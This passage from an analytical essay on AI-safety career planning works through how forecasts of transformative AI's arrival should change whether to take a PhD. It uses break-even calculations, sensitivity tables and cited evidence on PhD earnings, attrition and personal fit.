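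Tristan Cook, commenting on Lawsen's post, wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should be doing PhDs. He thought the best number had probably fallen as forecasts shortened. Lawsen doubted that it makes sense to allocate talent by first deciding what fraction of people should do what. But individuals can apply Cook's idea themselves, because he also described it as a higher bar for personal fit. Someone who would have been a borderline PhD candidate on a long timeline should now do something else, while an outstanding candidate might still go ahead.

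### New graduates and senior officials

Career stage is a better guide to which date a person should prepare for. In the May 2026 interview that Qureshi summarised, Todd set out three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows in about 2028–2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

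According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, Todd thinks most people can help more in the middle scenario than in the fastest. Someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 to 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore advises younger people to focus on somewhat later dates, and established people, who have less left to gain, on the short scenarios.

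The best year to aim for is the one with the highest product of ability, leverage and the probability of arrival. That product peaks when the yearly percentage growth in a person's ability no longer makes up for the fall in the other two. Todd said that ability rises over time while leverage falls, and that the best year is where the two curves cross. That can't be quite right, because the curves are in different units, and changing the units would move the crossing.

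The next table applies this to people whose impact comes entirely at the moment of arrival, assuming that leverage falls by a sixth each year, as it would with logarithmic returns in a field growing 20% a year. Each figure is the change in a person's expected impact from one possible arrival year to the next.

| Growth in ability over ten years | Yearly chance of arrival 5% | Yearly chance of arrival 20% |
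|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (a senior official) | −19% | −32% |
| 10 times (a new graduate, low estimate) | 0% | −16% |
| 100 times (a new graduate, high estimate) | +25% | +6% |

A senior official should prepare for the earliest dates on either forecast. For the graduate, Todd's advice to aim later clearly holds at the high end of his range. At the low end, all years are about equally good if the yearly chance is 5%, and the earliest dates are best if it is 20%. Ability also grows more slowly with experience, so even for the fastest learner, aiming later eventually stops helping.

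Aiming for a later date doesn't have to mean studying first. The official in Todd's comparison gained most of their ability by working in government, and a graduate who takes a junior policy job now starts on the same path. The multiple of 10 to 100 compares two stages of one career, so it doesn't show how much a degree adds.

In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin put to Ord the argument that most people should focus on early arrival, partly because work aimed at it transfers well to later dates. Ord largely accepted this for people who already do AI safety research, but he gave a similar case where it doesn't fit, that of someone entering government with perhaps a 50% chance of a senior position on AI policy by 2035.

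On Ord's forecast, there is about a 60% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the start of 2035. The person therefore has about a 30% chance of holding the senior position in time, so the position must have a little over three times the impact of an immediate alternative to be worth pursuing. Todd's estimate is well above that. If transformative AI instead has a constant 20% chance of arriving each year, the person's chance falls to about 8% and the multiple needed rises to 12. That is just above the bottom of Todd's range, so the plan still makes sense unless his lowest figure is right. The multiple can be smaller if the junior jobs along the way are useful in themselves.

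### Self-serving estimates and personal fit

Since people supply their own numbers, they can easily justify what they already wanted to do. Kidd warns against adjusting probabilities to suit a preferred plan. One of his commenters often heard aspiring researchers say they had chosen a PhD because they would have basically no impact if AGI came soon. Assuming zero impact in the early case settles the choice before any calculation.

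The bias can also favour urgency. A student who is bored at university can find a forecast early enough to justify leaving. It helps to work out how wrong each estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the student's sprint example, at even odds, the impact of the slow investment on a medium timeline could fall from 50 to 7 before the two paths tied, so the choice doesn't depend on the exact figure. When the margin is narrower, people should be more suspicious of estimates they want to be true.

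A plan's effect on motivation may also cancel out a narrow advantage. A commenter on Kidd's post imagined someone who would have eight times as much impact on a long timeline but thinks a short one is seven times as likely. Preparing for the long timeline has a seventh more expected impact, but the person would spend every day preparing for something they think probably won't happen. If that made them 12.5% less productive, the advantage would be gone.

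Lawsen's main objection to all such calculations is that different forecasts don't change the value of most options very much, whereas how well a person suits a particular PhD can change it enormously. Cook disagreed that forecasts matter so little. Todd took a position in between, accepting that moving the median forecast from 25 years to 20 makes little difference, but he thought the decision could be quite sensitive to the probability of arrival within ten years.

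The arithmetic supports Todd. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, a payoff six years away keeps 85% of its value if the median is 25 years, 81% if it is 20, and 66% if it is ten. Differences of that size shouldn't matter to someone who would be twice as good in one career as in another. But with a median of three years, the payoff keeps only 25%, and even a threefold advantage in fit would not justify the wait.

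People disagree about how fixed personal fit is. The student who compared the sprint with the slow investment thought that career advice overrates fit, because people can learn most things. A reader who works with analytical people at different career stages replied that the most effective ones had all felt a natural pull towards their field, which made it easier to keep working in it for years. Both relied on impressions. Programmes such as MATS have found it hard to predict from an application how well someone will do.

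A person can find out with less commitment by trying the work. One of Kidd's commenters advised anyone who expects to be a great researcher in ten years, but has never done research, to take an internship or publish something before starting graduate school. But such trials sacrifice more value when timelines are short. With a median timeline of three years, a three-month trial reduces the value of everything that follows by about 6%, compared with 1.7% on Todd's 2022 assumptions.

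## A five-year PhD worked through with every part

A PhD is the longest course that people who want to work on AI safety commonly consider, so its estimated value depends on more of the model's assumptions than a one-year course's does. Suppose a student with 20 working years ahead of her can choose between a research job that starts now and a five-year PhD. During the PhD she produces half as much as she would in the job (a = 0.5), because a PhD is partly an entry-level research job, as Alex Lawsen argued. A year's work has its full value only if transformative AI has not arrived by the end of that year, so the survival chance for year t is (1 − h)^t.

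Her break-even gain is half the total weight of the five PhD years divided by the total weight of the 15 years after them. If AI never arrived and every year counted equally, that would be 2.5/15, or 17%.

### One forecast step by step

With a 10% yearly chance of arrival, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The survival chance is 90% for year one, 59% for year five and 12% for year 20. The first five years add up to 3.69 and the other 15 to 4.22.
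2. The student gives up half of the first total, or 1.84. Her break-even gain is 1.84/4.22, or 44%.
3. If a quarter of her yearly impact remains possible after arrival (f = 0.25), the weight of each year is 0.25 + 0.75 × S. The totals rise to 4.01 and 6.92, and the break-even gain falls to 29%.
4. If f is 0 but leverage falls by 15% a year, the weight of year t is S × 0.85^t. The totals are 2.40 and 0.84, and the break-even gain is 143%.
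5. With both changes together, the totals are 2.59 and 1.20, and the break-even gain is 108%.

The same steps give the break-even gain for other forecasts:

| Yearly chance of arrival | f = 0 | f = 0.25 | f = 0, leverage falls 15% a year | f = 0.25, leverage falls 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 23% | 100% | 89% |
| 10% | 44% | 29% | 143% | 108% |
| 20% | 106% | 35% | 295% | 134% |
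| 30% | 249% | 33% | 621% | 138% |
| 60% | 4,800% | 23% | 11,000% | 102% |

If the student produced nothing during the PhD, every figure would double.

The top row is close to Toby Ord's forecast. In his interview with Wiblin, his median date for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science was still 2038, which implies a yearly chance of about 5.6%. The bottom two rows match the forecast from Lifland and colleagues, whose 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 implies about 31–60% a year. The two forecasts use different milestones, so they belong in different columns. An f near 0 suits Ord's forecast and gives a break-even gain of about 29%, while a higher f may suit the forecast from Lifland and colleagues.

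### How the assumptions interact

At a 30% yearly chance of arrival, raising f from 0 to 0.25 lowers the break-even gain from 249% to 33%. With f at 0.25, the break-even gain falls as the yearly chance rises above about 20%, and at 60% it is 23%, the same as at 5%. When AI will almost certainly arrive within a year or two, most of the PhD years also fall after arrival and count for only a quarter, so the student gives up less.

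However, if the training gain disappears when transformative AI arrives, the break-even gain at a 30% yearly chance of arrival is 347%, higher than if all work after arrival were worthless.

Falling leverage brings back most of the penalty that the post-arrival share, f, removed. At a 30% yearly chance of transformative AI and an f of 0.25, it raises the break-even gain from 33% to 138%. The post-arrival share helps the PhD by giving weight to distant years, which falling leverage discounts most. Work in year 20 counts for 5% as much as work in year one.

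That result depends on what makes leverage fall. The last column assumes that work loses value every calendar year, both before and after arrival. This fits a field that people keep joining. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. With logarithmic returns, that would reduce the value of each person's work by 9–20% a year, so 15% is near the middle.

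But leverage may depend on the arrival date instead, so that if AI arrives early, leverage stays high throughout the student's career. In that case, a 15% fall in leverage combined with a 30% yearly chance of arrival has the same effect as raising the yearly chance to 40.5%. With f at 0.25, the break-even gain is 30% instead of 138%, and it stays between 22% and 35% in every row. The two versions give the same answer when f is 0, so the difference matters only to people who expect to be useful after arrival.

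tlevin's estimates of when people will make the important decisions about AI offer a rough check. For a PhD that runs from January 2027 to the end of 2031 and keeps its value after 2036, they give a break-even gain of 25%. Adding tlevin's multipliers for leverage raises it to 81%. Both figures are close to those in the table for a 5–10% yearly chance and an f of 0.25.

### Which assumptions matter most

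The next table starts from a 20% yearly chance of arrival with constant leverage and changes one assumption at a time. Each range runs from the value most favourable to the PhD to the least favourable, except in the last row, where the break-even gain at f = 0.25 is highest at a yearly chance of around 20–25%.

| Assumption | Range tried | Break-even gain if f = 0.25 | Break-even gain if f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
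| Change in the value of a year's work | Rises 8% a year to falls 15% a year | 16–134% | 61–295% |
| Post-arrival share | 1 to 0 | 17–106% | 17–106% |
| Working years left | 40 to 10 | 17–85% | 103–153% |
| Output during the PhD | 80% of the job's output to none | 14–70% | 43–213% |
| Length of the PhD | 3 to 7 years | 19–54% | 49–199% |
| Yearly chance of arrival | 5% to 60% | 23–35% | 27–4,800% |

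The yearly chance of arrival, the input people argue about most, has the least effect on the result if f is 0.25 and by far the most if f is 0. A student who has not decided whether her work will count after arrival therefore can't tell how much weight to give a new forecast. The value of a year's work ranks first in the third column only because the calculation ties that value to the calendar year. If the value depends on the arrival date instead, the range shrinks to 32–35%.

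People who earned American computer science doctorates in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, and 6.8 from the start of graduate school, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Extending the PhD from five years to six raises the break-even gain from 35% to 44% in the central case with f at 0.25. With a 30% yearly chance and an f of 0, the gain rises from 249% to 378%. PhDs take three years in some countries, so a student who thinks the yearly chance is high and f is low has a strong reason to apply there.

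Both tables also assume that the student knows the yearly chance. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, and that work after AI arrives is worthless, her break-even gain is 38%. That is much closer to the 27% she would need if the chance were 5% than to the 249% she would need if it were 30%. A PhD that made her 60% more productive would be a good choice on average, raising her impact by 21% if the chance is 5% and reducing it by 32% if it is 30%. If work counted three times as much in the 30% case, the break-even gain would be 56%, and the same PhD would only just be worth taking.

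### Whether a PhD can deliver the gain

Earnings give a rough idea of what a degree adds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Education pays* reports that Americans with a doctorate had median weekly earnings of $2,278 in 2024, 24% more than those with a master's degree ($1,840) and 48% more than those with a bachelor's ($1,543). Part of each premium reflects the kind of people who take doctorates. *Returns to Specific Graduate Degrees*, by Altonji and Zhu, uses Texas records to estimate how much 121 graduate degrees themselves raise earnings. The average was about 17%, only as much as the student would need if AI never arrived.

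A gain of 48% is enough for every forecast if f is 0.25 and leverage is constant. If f is 0, it is enough only when the yearly chance of transformative AI is about 10% or less. It is not enough for any forecast if the value of work falls by 15% every calendar year.

*Individual Returns to a PhD Education in the Netherlands* (2014) measures the payoff over nearly the same horizon, comparing people with PhDs to people with master's degrees over the first 20 years of their careers. The average annual return to the PhD was not significantly different from zero, because higher pay later only made up for lower pay during the PhD and just after it. If transformative AI might arrive within those 20 years, the later pay counts for less and no longer makes up for the lower early pay.

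The average may also hide large differences between graduates. Benjamin, Miloucheva and Vigezzi (2025), in *The Opportunity Cost of a PhD*, found that Canadians with PhDs eventually earned more than those with master's degrees, but mainly if they got academic jobs and kept working later in life. Recent PhD graduates have done worse, largely because fewer of them get academic jobs.

The case for a PhD is much stronger if it opens a career the student could not otherwise enter. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training research leads. If leading research would triple her impact, the PhD is worth taking in every row where f is 0.25. If f is 0, it is worth taking at a 20% yearly chance with constant leverage, but not at 30%. The same essay says that a PhD isn't the best preparation for most roles, and that people who want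 to be strong empirical researchers should start as research engineers on a great team. For them, a PhD's gain over the job could be zero or negative.

One commenter on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* had avoided a PhD partly because industry paid more, and later became an independent researcher. Without a PhD, the commenter found it harder to learn rigour, publish papers and gain credibility, but still thought the freedom to learn only skills that help with alignment was worth it. This suggests that a PhD has real benefits, but that people can get some of them in other ways.

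### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out learning on the job. Suppose output in the job grows by 3.3% a year, as American earnings do between the ages of 25 and 34. In the central case with f at 0.25, the break-even gain over the job falls from 35% to 25%, because later years now count for more. But the job would have made her 18% more productive by the time she graduates, so to break even she has to finish the PhD 47% more productive than she is today.

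The option to quit makes a PhD more attractive, though *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that leaving might upset a supervisor and indirectly harm the AI safety community.

Many students also leave without having planned to. The Council of Graduate Schools (2008) found that 57% of American doctoral students finished within ten years, and only 41% of those in computer science. These students started in the 1990s, so the rates may have changed. Bahnson and Berdanier, in *Current Trends in Attrition Considerations of Graduate Engineering Students*, surveyed engineering students in 2021 and found that 31% of the PhD students had in the previous month seriously considered leaving without the degree.

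If the student has a 60% chance of finishing and gains nothing from an unfinished PhD, the break-even gain in the central case rises from 35% to 46% when students who quit leave after two years, and to 58% when they leave at the end of the fifth. Benjamin and colleagues found that people who withdrew late from a PhD also had the largest earnings penalty. A student who decides in the second year whether to stay can keep most of the benefit of being able to quit and avoid most of the loss.

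Personal fit affects both the gain from a PhD and the student's output during it. A student who suits the work and produces 60% as much as in a job needs a gain of 28% to break even. One who struggles and produces 30% as much needs 49%, and will probably gain less as well. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Lauren Kuhns, who began a psychology PhD despite a nagging doubt that it was right for her. She didn't enjoy it, left academia as soon as she finished, and found that the degree did little to help her get the jobs she wanted. Someone in her position would not have reached the break-even gain on any forecast.

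The return also depends on the field. In Altonji and Zhu's estimates, the standard deviation across fields is as large as the average return. A degree in a field one standard deviation above the average raises earnings by about 40%, enough to justify the PhD in the central case, while a degree in a field one standard deviation below adds nothing.

Lawsen pointed out that the student's output is linked to the forecast, though the calculation treats the two as independent. If AI arrives soon, it will probably be because today's methods scaled up, and researchers find it harder to work on the most advanced models at a university than at a company. The student's work during the PhD may therefore be worth least if AI arrives soon. If she produces only 20% as much as she would in the job, the break-even gain at a 30% yearly chance and an f of 0.25 rises from 33% to 54%.
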